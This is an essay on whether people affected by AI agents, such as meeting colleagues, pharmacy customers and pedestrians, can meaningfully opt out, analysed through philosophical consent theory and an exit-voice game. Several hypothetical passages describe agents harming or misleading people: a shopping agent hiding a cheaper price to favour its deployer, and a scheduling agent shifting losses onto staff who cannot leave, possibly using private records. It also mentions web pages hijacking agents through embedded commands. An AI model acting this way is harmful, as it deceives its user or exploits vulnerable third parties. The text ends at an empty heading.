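# When people affected by an AI agent's actions cannot meaningfully opt out

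## Who is affected by an AI agent without having agreed to it?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal for someone by taking actions such as sending messages, booking appointments, buying goods, editing records, recording conversations and sometimes moving machines. These actions also affect people who never asked for them. A worker finds the meeting rooms full because a manager's agent had booked them. A pedestrian steps around a delivery robot. Some of these people could have refused, some could have refused only by giving up something important, and some never knew there was anything to refuse. How far any of them can be said to have agreed is a question for philosophy and law as well as for the people who build agents.

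### From answering to acting

A chatbot produces text that a person then has to act on. If someone asks about a trip, a chatbot writes an itinerary, while an agent can buy the tickets. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that the need for a person to act reduces the harm a chatbot can do. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products. A chatbot can write malicious code, which does nothing until somebody runs it, whereas an agent can break into a website directly.

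Definitions of "agent" vary. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them partly on their own, using tools when a goal requires it. Staufer and colleagues used four stricter tests to decide which products to count. An agent must make consequential decisions without continuous user input. It must break a broad goal into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions (a tool is a program the model can operate, such as a browser or an email client). It must be able to change things through write access to a computer. And it must handle vague instructions across different kinds of task.

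For people other than its user, an agent's most important property is its write access, meaning its ability to change data or take actions. Of the 13 business agents in the index, eight connect to customer databases and update records. All five browser agents click and type on web pages, and seven of the 30 products are marketed for tasks like filling in forms, ordering and booking. Six can start when an email arrives or a database entry changes, and run without human involvement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, warns that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to reverse.

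### The people around an agent

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, deals with three parties. The principal gives the authority, the agent acts on it, and the third party is whoever the agent deals with. Riedl and Desai criticise computer science for mostly theorising only the agent and the person who sets its goal. The legal terms can be applied to software with some care, since a program, unlike a human agent, does not agree to serve and cannot be sued for exceeding its authority. For AI, a principal is a person or organisation the agent acts for and whose instructions it follows. A third party is anyone the agent affects but does not act for, which is broader than the legal sense because it includes people who never deal with the agent.

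The user is the principal who gives the agent its task, such as a homeowner who has Google's automated caller phone local roofers for prices.

A deployer is the business that puts an agent into service, and it may or may not be the user. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiff alleges that a voice agent from the company SoundHound answered her call to a Chipotle restaurant. She alleges that the agent transcribed the call, collected her name and card details, and kept them to improve SoundHound's models. She heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but says it didn't mention that another company would use the recording. The restaurant is the deployer, and the agent answers the phone on its behalf.

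The interests of deployer and user can also conflict. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent whose user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it for $450 because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the lower price.

A counterparty is a third party who chooses to deal with the agent, such as a roofer who answers a call from Google's agent and quotes a price. According to Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026), Google confirmed in May that such calls for home repair, beauty and pet care would roll out across the United States over the summer. The roofer can answer the questions or hang up, but some counterparties don't know they are dealing with an agent, so they can't make that choice. Riedl and Desai point to bots that reserve restaurant tables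 to resell the reservations. The restaurant believes it has a customer, and if nobody turns up, the table goes unused and the restaurant may have no one to charge.

A bystander is a third party who did not choose to deal with the agent. Someone who joins a video call where another participant is running an AI notetaker chose to attend the meeting but did not choose the notetaker. Public places offer clearer examples. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) draws on six hours of video of floor-cleaning robots at a large European airport. One recurring problem it discusses is that a robot stops suddenly, the people near it stop too, and nobody is sure who should go first. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study of delivery robots on crowded streets, found that the machines were "passively accommodated by people". Each pedestrian is delayed by only a few seconds,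 but the delay falls on them and not on the robot's operator.

AI agents in office and booking software can harm people who aren't using them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the examples of an agent that cancels another passenger's travel and one that sends a message in an employee's name.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses "bystander" more broadly, for anyone in the environment who can act there but "is not the target of assistance". That would also include the roofer. The narrower sense is more useful for thinking about consent, because it separates people who had a choice about the agent from people who had none.

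An AI agent's action can affect people far removed from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the effects of a single purchase order placed by an agent. The order changes the vendor's order book, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and, if the product is safety-critical, the risk to workers. None of these people took part in the delegation that authorised the order. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. A rival who loses a sale to a better offer has no obvious complaint, though the workers' case looks different. Requiring consent from everyone affected would bring trade to a halt, so consent cannot be necessary for every effect an agent has on a third party. Part of the difficulty is deciding which effects need it.

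### What makes an opt-out meaningful

People can refuse an AI agent before it acts, object once it has started, or leave. Google, for example, lets a business switch off automated calls in the settings of its online profile, and a shop owner who gets such a call can tell the automated caller to stop ringing. Trying to change a practice by objecting to it is called voice. Escaping an effect by leaving the place, group or service where it occurs is called exit, and whatever a person loses by leaving, in money, time, relationships or opportunities, is the exit cost. People can also stay but limit what they take part in. In ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), the corporate lawyer Justin Daniels describes staying in the meeting but discussing nothing of substance until the notetaker is off.

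An opt-out is meaningful only when the person knows about the agent, has an alternative to being affected by it, can take that alternative without too great a burden, and has their decision to opt out respected.

Google's arrangement for businesses does fairly well by this standard. The owner hears the call and can refuse with one sentence or a change of settings. A business that refuses may lose some customers if people come to prefer businesses that answer, and refusing may not stop every call, since Google says a business may still get occasional manual calls to confirm its details.

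Bleicher and Landis discuss a second lawsuit, against the notetaking company Granola. According to the complaint, Granola's software captures sound from the user's own microphone and speakers, so no visible bot joins the meeting, and the company advertises this as a feature. The software can notify the other participants, but only if the customer turns that option on. On certain plans, the company also allegedly uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Participants without a Granola account cannot make that choice.

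The most common reason people haven't agreed to an AI agent is probably that they don't know they are dealing with one. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents they studied had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that the system is an AI. Some of these agents may still disclose it, but without documentation a stranger can't rely on that.

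The burden of opting out is harder to judge, because an alternative nearly always exists in some form. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, Kane (2026) discusses the standard advice that people who dislike data collection should abstain. Giving up a smartphone stops the phone from collecting data, but it also cuts a person off from much of their community, and Kane considers that a false choice. As a better model, Kane points to research on human subjects, where participants learn the purpose and risks of a study and, in nearly all studies, can withdraw at any time.

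There is little sign that agent systems have the mechanisms needed to act on an affected person's objection. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. They found clear evidence of monitoring records of what agents did in 37 of them, but clear evidence of contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge an action and have it reviewed, in only one. Their sample cannot show what companies do privately, but it favoured documents rich in technical detail, which makes the gap more striking. An objection also has to arrive in time. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a confirmation step "records consent too late" if it comes after the payment has been made or the message sent.

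The way agents rank instructions is another obstacle to opting out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives no authority of its own to text that reaches a model through a tool or a quoted document. Without this rule, any web page could hijack an agent by containing commands. But the rule also means that a manager's agent treats a colleague's email saying "please stop taking our rooms" as information, not as an instruction. The agent has to follow the request only if someone with authority over it, or one of its standing rules, requires it to.

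### Consent and its substitutes

If a person has a meaningful opt-out and does not use it, have they consented? Philosophers largely agree on most of what consent requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports that writers on medicine require the patient to be sufficiently capable, informed and free. A. John Simmons gives a longer list in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998). The person must know the crucial facts and intend to give consent, and so to change what others may do. They must also be competent, which can rule out the very young or the intoxicated. The agreement must be voluntary, so coercion, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage all undermine it. Its content must also be acceptable. For example, most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. Some scholars think people also cannot validly consent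 to certain kinds of surveillance, including robotaxis that record passers-by.

It is less settled whether consent also requires outward behaviour. *Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) lists this as an open question, since a mental attitude may be enough. Even if it is, there is a practical case for requiring the behaviour when AI agents are involved, because neither the software nor its user can inspect a stranger's attitudes.

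The knowledge condition need not be demanding. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. In the paper's example, Daria proposes to kiss Ezra, who says yes because he thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough. Ezra has given no consent at all, rather than defective consent. A participant who does not know that a notetaker is running understands even less than Ezra, who knew he was being asked a question.

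Acquiescence is going along with something without authorising it. A pedestrian who makes way for a delivery robot acquiesces. She means to avoid a collision, and it would be odd to say that she has given the delivery company permission. Silence can sometimes be tacit consent, which is shown by conduct or silence rather than by an explicit statement. If the chair of a meeting proposes a new time, asks for objections and waits, the people who say nothing have agreed to it. Simmons allows tacit consent only in "a clear, noncoercive choice situation", and philosophers have disagreed since Locke and Hume about whether simply remaining somewhere can ever be such a situation.

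Hypothetical consent is a claim about what people would have agreed to had someone asked. Simmons accepts one version of it as real justification by consent, as when doctors treat an unconscious accident victim who would agree if able. He argues that appeals to what fully rational people would accept are really arguments that an arrangement is good, and must be judged as such. A company makes this second kind of argument when it defends its calendar software by saying that any reasonable colleague would welcome an efficient calendar. The company could ask these colleagues, who, unlike the accident victim, are able to answer.

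One person's agreement also cannot easily stand in for another's. Simmons holds that even a majority has authority over an individual only if that individual first agreed to be governed by it. By that reasoning, a user who accepts an AI product's terms agrees only for themselves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as an unanswered question: whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders who have never interacted with it?

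### Ten colleagues and a calendar

Yang and colleagues describe a case in which no one intends harm. A manager's AI scheduling assistant improves the manager's calendar by repeatedly reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for other team members to arrange their own work. The assistant need not represent their lost flexibility as a harm; it is simply part of the environment in which the assistant operates.

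Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent saves the manager 5 hours a month, while each of ten colleagues loses 1 hour a month hunting for rooms and moving meetings. Any colleague can escape by changing teams, but the lost contacts, unfamiliar work and other drawbacks would be as bad for them as losing 4 hours a month.

Together the colleagues lose 10 hours so that the manager can gain 5. Yet each of them loses 1 hour by staying and would lose 4 by leaving, so staying is the better choice, and it still would be if they lost 2 or 3 hours. They may not know that an agent caused the shortage, since they see only a full calendar. If they find out, the person to complain to is the manager, who benefits from the bookings and may also decide their pay.

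So all ten stay, and the main question is whether staying counts as consent to what the agent does. If it does not, taking an hour a month from each of them would need another justification, and someone would have to decide how much weight the agent should give those hours against the manager's five.

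## Does staying where you are count as agreeing?

The manager in the scheduling example could defend the agent by arguing that all ten colleagues accepted losing the hour, since anyone who minded could have left the team and nobody did. This argument relies on exit-as-consent, the view that people who could leave but stay have thereby agreed. Philosophers have mostly debated this view as a theory of why citizens must obey the state. Changing teams is much easier than changing countries, but the arguments apply to offices and shops too.

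### The case for exit-as-consent

In *The Speech of the Laws*, an excerpt from Plato's dialogue *Crito*, Socrates explains why he will not escape from Athens before his execution. He imagines the city's laws arguing that any Athenian who has come of age and seen how the city works may take his goods and move to a colony or another city, and that one who stays has entered "an implied contract" to do as they command. Socrates hardly ever left Athens, had his children there, and could have proposed banishment as his penalty at his trial. Besides leaving, Athenians could try to convince the city that its commands were wrong.

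John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether they own land there, lodge for a week or merely travel on the highway. But this obligation ends when the enjoyment ends, and a person becomes a member of the society only by an express promise, not by living quietly under its laws.

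*Consent by Residence* (Puryear, 2019) sets out the steps of the philosopher Harry Beran's version of the argument. Beran thought educated adults know that by remaining in a state when they come of age, they accept full membership of it. They also know that the state is an association with rules, and that accepting membership of such an association, without coercion or deception, creates an obligation to obey its rules. Remaining therefore creates an obligation to obey. A person who never draws this conclusion may be negligent, since people should consider what their new status commits them to.

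The attraction of all this is that people end up bound only by their own choices, and nobody has to go round asking them.

### Hume's two objections

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume calls consent the best foundation a government can have, but says that governments have rarely had it.

Hume's first objection is that staying can imply consent only where a person "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". Most people, he thought, believe that they owe allegiance to their ruler by birth. It would be absurd to infer that they chose it when they would deny that there was anything to choose.

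Second, Hume argues that some people have no real alternative to staying. A poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the ocean and drowning, so staying on board does not show that he accepts it.

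A rich man who could emigrate but thinks of himself as a born subject is a counterexample of the first kind, and a penniless reader of Locke is one of the second. Hume accepted one fairly good case of tacit consent, a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. The office equivalent would be a new employee who read about the scheduling agent before joining the team.

Beran answered the artisan example with two others, which Klosko (1991) restates in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*. A patient will die without treatment, and the hospital admits only people who promise to follow its rules. An innocent woman will be convicted of murder unless she hires an expensive lawyer. Neither wants to make the promise and both face a terrible alternative, yet the patient has to follow the rules and the woman has to pay. So a bad alternative does not by itself cancel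 an agreement.

Klosko agrees that the patient's promise to the hospital and the client's promise to the lawyer are binding, but denies that these cases show that staying in a country counts as consent. The hospital did not cause the illness, and the lawyer did not bring the charge. If the hospital had infected the patient in order to sell him the cure, his promise would be no more binding than a promise to a gunman. A state that tells its eighteen-year-olds to consent or emigrate is closer to the gunman, because it created the bad alternative to extract the promise.

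The manager's position is less clear. The agent caused the shortage of rooms, but the manager did not set it up to make anyone agree to anything, and changing teams was already hard before the agent arrived. Klosko's argument would apply more directly if the manager announced that everybody must accept the agent or transfer.

Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, tries to defend Locke's view that staying can count as consent. He does so by improving the alternatives to staying. In his ideal arrangement, everyone can acquire a fair share of land and declare it independent, so dissenters have somewhere to go. He concedes that this won't be enough for many people, since no amount of land makes a solitary life nearly as good as life in society. For them, staying shows consent only if they have a wide range of societies to choose from and the means to move easily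 and do well in several of them. Few people live under such conditions. An office where employees can transfer freely among a dozen similar teams would come closer than most countries do.

### When silence does bind

Consent can still be given silently. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, uses the case of a chairman who moves the next compulsory board meeting from Thursday to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. The silent members have given him the right to move the meeting, which he does not normally have, and they are now obliged to attend on Tuesday, just as if they had said yes.

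Simmons thinks silence counts as consent under five conditions:

1. It is perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period when objections are welcome or clearly in order, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person can tell when that period ends.
4. The accepted way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
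5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

Conditions 1 to 3 exclude people who are silent because they misunderstood something, and conditions 4 and 5 exclude those who found objecting too hard or too dangerous. If board members could object only by resigning and forfeiting their company benefits, their silence would fail both conditions 4 and 5. If tradition required objectors to perform a perfect back handspring, their silence would fail only condition 4. But Simmons does not excuse mere discomfort, so a member who keeps quiet because they are nervous about speaking to the chairman, or afraid of losing a lift to the station, has still consented.

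Simmons separates consent as an attitude of approval from consent as an act, and only the act changes anyone's rights. A board member who consents to a new meeting time can still be bound by it even if they resent it. Similarly, a colleague who likes the manager's agent has not authorised it by liking it.

Ordinary residence usually fails these conditions, since most people never face a clear choice between consenting and leaving. Simmons thinks Locke confused consent with other sources of obligation. Someone who uses the roads and enjoys the protection of the law may owe something in return out of fairness or gratitude, but not because they agreed to it. Athens, as Socrates describes it, came closer to meeting the conditions because it openly offered its citizens the choice. The philosopher Joseph Tussman argued that a modern state could do the same, and that the choice could still be voluntary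 even if emigrating was unpleasant. Simmons doubts this, because a state could pay the fares of its poorest emigrants, but they could not pack their home, family and friends "on the boat with one's books and television set".

### Puryear's defence of consent by residence

Stephen Puryear thinks philosophers gave up too quickly on the view that staying in a country counts as consent. Critics say consent must be intentional, informed and voluntary, and that staying is usually none of these. Puryear replies to each objection.

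To show that a person can consent without intending to, he describes arriving at a port terminal in Barbados with a prominent sign that read "ENTERING THIS FACILITY IS DEEMED VALID CONSENT TO SCREENING OR INSPECTION." He read it, understood it and went in. He wanted to reach the streets of Bridgetown, not to agree to a search or communicate agreement, yet he could hardly have complained if the guards had searched him. Similarly, a man who tells the police they may search his home has consented, even if he is only pretending to and plans to turn them away.

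Puryear then argues that a person need not even intend to stay. A host announces that guests are welcome to stay late, but that anyone there after ten o'clock agrees to a cleaning charge on their credit card. One guest hears this and means to leave in time, but she gets absorbed in conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear says the host may charge her anyway, because she knew the terms and nobody stopped her from leaving.

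These examples are persuasive, and Simmons himself later allowed that a diner who should have known that restaurants charge for food has to pay, whatever he intended. Edward argues in *Unintentional Consent* that a board member who daydreams through the chairman's announcement can also be bound by his silence, if he is responsible for not listening. People would still be protected from strangers claiming their consent, because they would be bound only by signs of consent they were responsible for giving.

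Puryear's reply to the objection about knowledge is weaker. He grants that most citizens may not realise that staying is a way of consenting, but thinks it is enough that they should have realised it. Educated adults understand that they submit to a foreign government's authority when they travel abroad. He argues that it would be irrational to accept that willingly entering a country is consent to its authority but deny that willingly remaining in one is too.

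But a traveller can know that foreign law applies to her without thinking that she agreed to it. She may suppose that it applies to everyone inside the border, whether they agree or not, which is roughly what Hume's born subjects think about their own country. Simmons, who has studied the question for decades, denies that residence is consent, so it seems harsh to call ordinary people inexcusably ignorant for failing to see residence as consent.

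In his reply on liberty, Puryear argues that staying can be voluntary even for someone who is unable to leave. He borrows an example from Locke, in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. The man is glad to stay and would do so even if the door were open. Puryear concludes that people stay voluntarily if they want to stay, whether or not they could leave. He contrasts this with Otsuka's example of someone who climbs a tree to escape a flood. She acts under duress because she chooses the tree only to avoid something worse.

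Puryear thinks most residents of a liberal democracy are like the man in the room. They find their country attractive in its own right, because of their ties to people, place or culture, or from inertia. He uses the same point against Simmons's charge that a state exploits people who have nowhere else to go when it treats their staying as consent. He says this kind of exploitation makes people do something against their will, whereas most residents are where they want to be. He makes an exception for brainwashing, which can produce the desire to stay by bypassing a person's reason, but he does not think a patriotic upbringing goes that far.

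### Does this answer Hume?

Staying where you are counts as agreeing only in part. Puryear concedes to Hume that people who remain only because they cannot leave, like the passenger who longs to get off the ship, do not consent by remaining. He guesses that they make up less than ten percent of the United States population, but cites no survey to support this. He has a fair point about everyone else, since a person who cannot leave may still be staying willingly. Hume's artisan, for example, might turn down a free passage abroad.

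Agreeing to something takes more than staying willingly. In the Barbados example, the person could refuse by not entering the terminal, and in the party example, by leaving before ten. The man in the locked room cannot leave, but nobody asks him to agree to anything. Suppose his host announces through the door that anyone still inside at ten agrees to pay $50. The man knows the terms and is delighted to stay for the company, so he appears to satisfy everything Puryear requires. Yet he has no way to refuse the charge, and it is hard to believe that he owes the money.

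Puryear could answer that the man would have stayed and paid even if the door had been open. That may be true, but his consent would then be hypothetical, and hypothetical consent needs its own defence.

Simmons also grants that people can freely choose what they could not have avoided. His example is a woman who decides to spend the evening at home without knowing that someone has blocked her exits. But she believes she has a choice, as Hume's first objection requires, whereas the man on the ship can see that the only way off is into the ocean.

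Simmons and Puryear disagree about what a person's attachments show. Simmons argues that home, family and friends make emigration a disaster, and so count against treating residence as consent. Puryear argues that ties to people and places show that residents want to be where they are, and so count in favour. Both descriptions can be true of the same person, because Puryear's is about whether she is glad to stay and Simmons's is about what she would lose by refusing. Consent gives people control over what others may do to them, and a person who can refuse only by giving up her friends has little of that control, however glad she is to stay.

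Puryear's test also has the awkward consequence that someone could consent to a tyranny by staying in it. A resident may see the regime for what it is, yet love her town and her friends and have no wish to live anywhere else. She stays willingly, and if the regime announces that staying is consent, she also knows what staying is taken to mean. Puryear limits his conclusion to liberal democracies and to the lawful actions of the state. But if the resident has not consented, something other than her willingness to stay must explain why.

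### The ten colleagues

The calendar case fails Simmons's first three conditions outright. The colleagues do not know that anyone might take their silence for agreement (condition 1). Nobody has asked for objections or told them how to object (condition 2). The bookings continue from month to month with no date by which to object (condition 3).

Whether conditions 4 and 5 hold depends on what objecting involves. If the only way to object is to change teams, condition 4 fails, because that is an unreasonable amount of trouble over meeting rooms. Condition 5 is a closer call, because losing the equivalent of 4 hours a month is a real burden, but perhaps not an "extremely" harmful one, and it is less than the resignation and lost benefits in Simmons's example. If a colleague can object by writing to the manager, condition 4 holds, and condition 5 depends on how the manager reacts. An awkward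 conversation would not make condition 5 fail, but a serious loss of pay or the end of a career might.

A proper notice could fix most of this. Suppose the manager writes to all ten that from next month an AI agent will reserve rooms for the manager's meetings, that this will probably take each of them about an hour a month, that anyone who objects should tell the office coordinator by Friday the 20th, and that the manager will treat silence after that date as agreement. This meets conditions 1 to 4, including the fourth because sending a message is easy. It does not meet condition 5. The manager can promise not to hold an objection against anyone, but the promise has to be true, and a colleague whose pay the manager decides may have reason to doubt it.

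Nine people may stay silent while one objects. Like the chairman's proposal, which affected the whole board, losing the rooms affects all ten colleagues, and the agent cannot easily take the rooms from nine and leave the tenth unaffected. Unless the manager changes the bookings, the tenth loses the hour despite refusing, and the others' silence does not count as the tenth's consent.

On Puryear's account, as on Simmons's, the colleagues have not consented before the notice goes out, because they could not reasonably have known about the agent. After that, the two accounts can differ. Suppose the notice offers no way to object and merely adds that anyone who remains on the team agrees to the bookings. A colleague who likes her team, and would stay even if transfers were painless, satisfies Puryear's conditions and has consented. On Simmons's account she has not, because changing teams is still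 the only way to refuse. Simmons's verdict seems better here, because she would also stay if the agent took two or three hours, so her staying is very little evidence of whether she accepts losing one.

Two recent defences of tacit consent attach less importance to leaving. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that a person has actually consented. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, defines it as the absence of active dissent rather than as residence. Either idea might suit everyday uses of an AI agent better than the older theory, since an agent could proceed until someone objected. But someone has to be able to receive the objection and act on it. If the manager's agent treats a colleague's complaint as just another piece of information, it will keep making bookings even though the complaint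 has rebutted the presumption of consent.

### A sign at the door

A pharmacy might post a sign at its entrance stating that customers who come in consent to an AI agent recording and transcribing what they say at the counter. Someone who walks past outside has not come in, so even by the sign's own terms, the pharmacy cannot claim that she consented if its microphones pick up her voice.

For someone who goes in, condition 1 depends on whether she noticed the sign and understood it. The Barbados sign was prominent, and Puryear read it. Many people walk through a door without reading what is on it, and on Simmons's account they have not consented. The philosopher Joseph Raz would seem to agree. He defines consent as behaviour that a person undertakes believing it will change what another may or must do, and someone who has not seen the sign has no such belief. But Raz does not require her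 to aim at that change. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* recounts an example in which visitors to a park receive notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules, though they typically go in just to enjoy themselves.

Puryear and Edward would ask whether the customer should have read the sign. If it was large, well lit and at eye level, perhaps she should have. If it was a small sticker among the opening hours and card logos, her ignorance is excusable and she has not consented on anyone's theory of consent.

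Condition 2 requires enough time to object and a known way to do so. The customer has a few seconds in the doorway, and her only way to object is to turn round. That may be enough for a simple sign, but not for one that refers her to a long privacy policy. Condition 3 is the easiest to satisfy, because a threshold marks the end of the period for objecting more clearly than most deadlines do. It is not met if the sign hangs inside the shop, since recording has already started by the time she can read it.

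The pharmacy could fix all of this with a better notice. It could post the notice outside, write it in plain words in the languages its customers speak, and explain what the agent records, who receives the recording and how to ask for service without it.

If conditions 4 and 5 are not met, rewording the sign will not change that. If there is another pharmacy next door, the customer can refuse by going there. If this is the only one open and she needs insulin tonight, refusing could put her in hospital, so her walking in is not evidence that she accepts the recording. A larger sign would inform her better, but it would not make refusing any easier. A counter without microphones would help, as would a pharmacist who turns the agent off when a customer asks.

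Who puts up the sign also matters. Otsuka holds that a landowner may mark the boundary of an estate and treat anyone who crosses it as agreeing to the rules of the household, even very strict ones. The pharmacy's owner can claim something similar, within limits, because the owner decides who comes in. A company that sends delivery robots along a public pavement cannot, because it has no right to keep pedestrians off the pavement and so has no permission to offer them in exchange for their agreement. If it put up a sign saying that everyone who uses the street consents to making way for its robots, people could read the sign and walk on without agreeing to anything.

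## What happens to people for whom leaving is expensive?

Even if staying on the team isn't consent, the manager might treat it as evidence that the agent does little harm, reasoning that somebody would have left or at least complained if the bookings were really bad. The more people stand to lose by leaving or complaining, the weaker that evidence is.

### Hirschman's three responses

The economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes what people do when a firm, organisation or state they deal with gets worse. They can leave (exit) or speak up (voice). For example, a buyer worried about unsafe cars can switch to another make or join other buyers in pressing the manufacturer. Hirschman uses "loyalty" to mean an attachment that makes some people stay and speak up even though they could leave.

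Hirschman worried that exit could weaken voice. When a public school declines, for example, the most dissatisfied parents may move their children to private schools. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, adds that school officials might welcome the drop in complaints.

The political theorist Brian Barry objected that leaving and speaking up are two separate choices. A person can leave and complain, or stay and say nothing, as the ten colleagues are doing.

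### A game between a citizen and a government

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turn Hirschman's idea into a game. Before it starts, a government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, for example by raising a tax. The citizen moves first and has three options:

- She can leave. She gets an exit payoff, E, and the government keeps the 1.
- She can stay and say nothing. She gets 0, and the government gets the 1 plus L, the value to it of keeping her.
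- She can object, which costs her v. The government then either gives back what it took or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying.

The game is easiest to solve from the end. A citizen whom the government has ignored will leave only if E is above 0, since she has lost v either way. The government can foresee this. If she will stay regardless, it gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving way, so it ignores her. If she will leave when ignored, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way only if L is above 1. The citizen can foresee the government's choice, so she objects at the start only if objecting will work and is worth the trouble.

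The government therefore gives way only if the citizen would lose less by leaving than the disputed benefit is worth, and the government values keeping her more than what it took. She started with 1 and would end up with E if she left, so she would lose 1 − E, which is less than the benefit's value of 1 whenever E is above 0.

In the calendar example, the disputed benefit is 1 hour and leaving takes 4, so E is 1 − 4 = −3. The manager can ignore a colleague's complaint, even if the team could hardly manage without her, because she won't leave. If changing teams took her only half an hour, her threat to leave would be credible, and the manager would have to weigh losing her against the 5 hours the agent saves.

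Clark and colleagues count a citizen as exiting whenever she withdraws her support, including by working less. In this sense, a colleague who stops volunteering for extra tasks has exited without changing teams, and she may lose far less than 4 hours by doing so. So some colleagues may have more leverage than the example suggests, provided the manager notices and cares.

A second version of the game starts one step earlier, with the government deciding whether to take anything. It takes from everyone except the people it needs who could also leave, so the people with the most power may never have to complain. Schoppa describes how Swedish governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market, could have moved its money abroad.

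### What staying reveals

A person who knows the monthly harm of staying (h) and the burden of leaving (c), both measured in hours, stays if h is less than c and leaves if h is greater. Anyone who watches her stay learns only that h is less than c. If c is 4 hours, she stays whether she loses 0, 1 or 3.9 hours a month to the agent.

Nobody leaves until each colleague is losing about 4 hours a month, which adds up to about 40 hours across the team, while the manager gains only 5. The team can therefore stay full even when the agent takes nearly eight times as much time from the colleagues as it saves the manager.

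If leaving took less time, people's staying would be better evidence that the agent saves more time than it wastes. The agent saves the manager 5 hours, which is half an hour for each of the ten colleagues. If leaving took each colleague half an hour and all ten stayed, each would be losing less than half an hour to the agent. Their combined loss would then be under 5 hours, less than the manager's saving. In the example, the agent wastes an hour of each colleague's time, so all ten would leave.

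Even the limited inference that h is less than c holds only if people know what they are losing. A colleague who has never heard of the agent may stay because she expects the room shortage to end next month, though she would have left if she had known it was permanent. Hirschman thought people often stay because they are "confident that things will soon get better".

Silence is no more informative, because citizens may say nothing either because they are satisfied or because they expect to be ignored, as Clark and colleagues point out. Their example is East Germany, whose government most observers considered stable and not very dependent on its citizens. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out for the first time since the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. People who had been quiet for decades were soon protesting in Leipzig and East Berlin. Soviet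 policy and other things were also changing in 1989, so the case illustrates the model but is a weaker test of it. Still, it is hard to believe that all those people had been content until that spring.

### Who ends up with the loss

Leaving may be harder for some of the ten colleagues than for others. Suppose five have skills that every team wants and would lose only half an hour by transferring. The other five would lose 7.5 hours by leaving, perhaps because a visa ties them to the job or because they look after a parent near this office. The average loss from leaving is still 4 hours. If the agent makes everyone who stays lose 1 hour, the first five leave.

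Suppose the manager tells the agent to avoid losing staff, and the rooms are spread over several floors, so the agent can choose whose meetings to displace. It could leave the five mobile colleagues alone and take 2 hours from each of the other five. The total loss would still be 10 hours, but nobody would leave. The agent could even take almost 7.5 hours from each of these five, or almost 37.5 in total, without anyone leaving.

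The agent doesn't need to know who is vulnerable for this to happen. It only has to learn that some people resign when it displaces their meetings and others don't. According to Clark and colleagues, Mexican governments did something similar on purpose between 1876 and 1929. They looked after industries that relied on advanced technology and skilled people, who could go elsewhere, and preyed on the general population.

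One protection for people who cannot leave is that others may not know they can't. In the game, a government that can't tell who is able to leave may give way to everyone who objects, if it thinks enough of them could go. Clark and colleagues advise citizens who can't leave not to reveal it. That may be difficult around an AI agent with access to staff emails and personnel records, which might be able to work out who has another job offer and who has a visa problem.

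### Why bystanders have less leverage than customers

If a pharmacy's recording agent annoys a customer and there is another pharmacy next door, she can go there instead, and the owner loses a sale. One sale may not matter much. Schoppa makes this point about healthcare, where no provider depends heavily on a single subscriber. But if enough customers leave, the owner has a reason to turn the agent off.

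A bystander usually has nothing that the agent's user would miss, so L in the game is about zero. L may even be negative, a case Clark and colleagues do not consider because their governments always gain something from keeping a citizen. A pedestrian who crosses the road to avoid a delivery robot gives it a clearer path. Crossing is easy and saves her some annoyance, but it gives the robot's operator no reason to change anything, and if the operator notices, it may conclude that the route works well.

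The ten colleagues are somewhere in between, because the manager needs them to do their jobs. People from another department who use the same meeting rooms are in a weaker position, because if they give up and meet in a café, the manager's agent has more free rooms to book.

### The case for making exit easier

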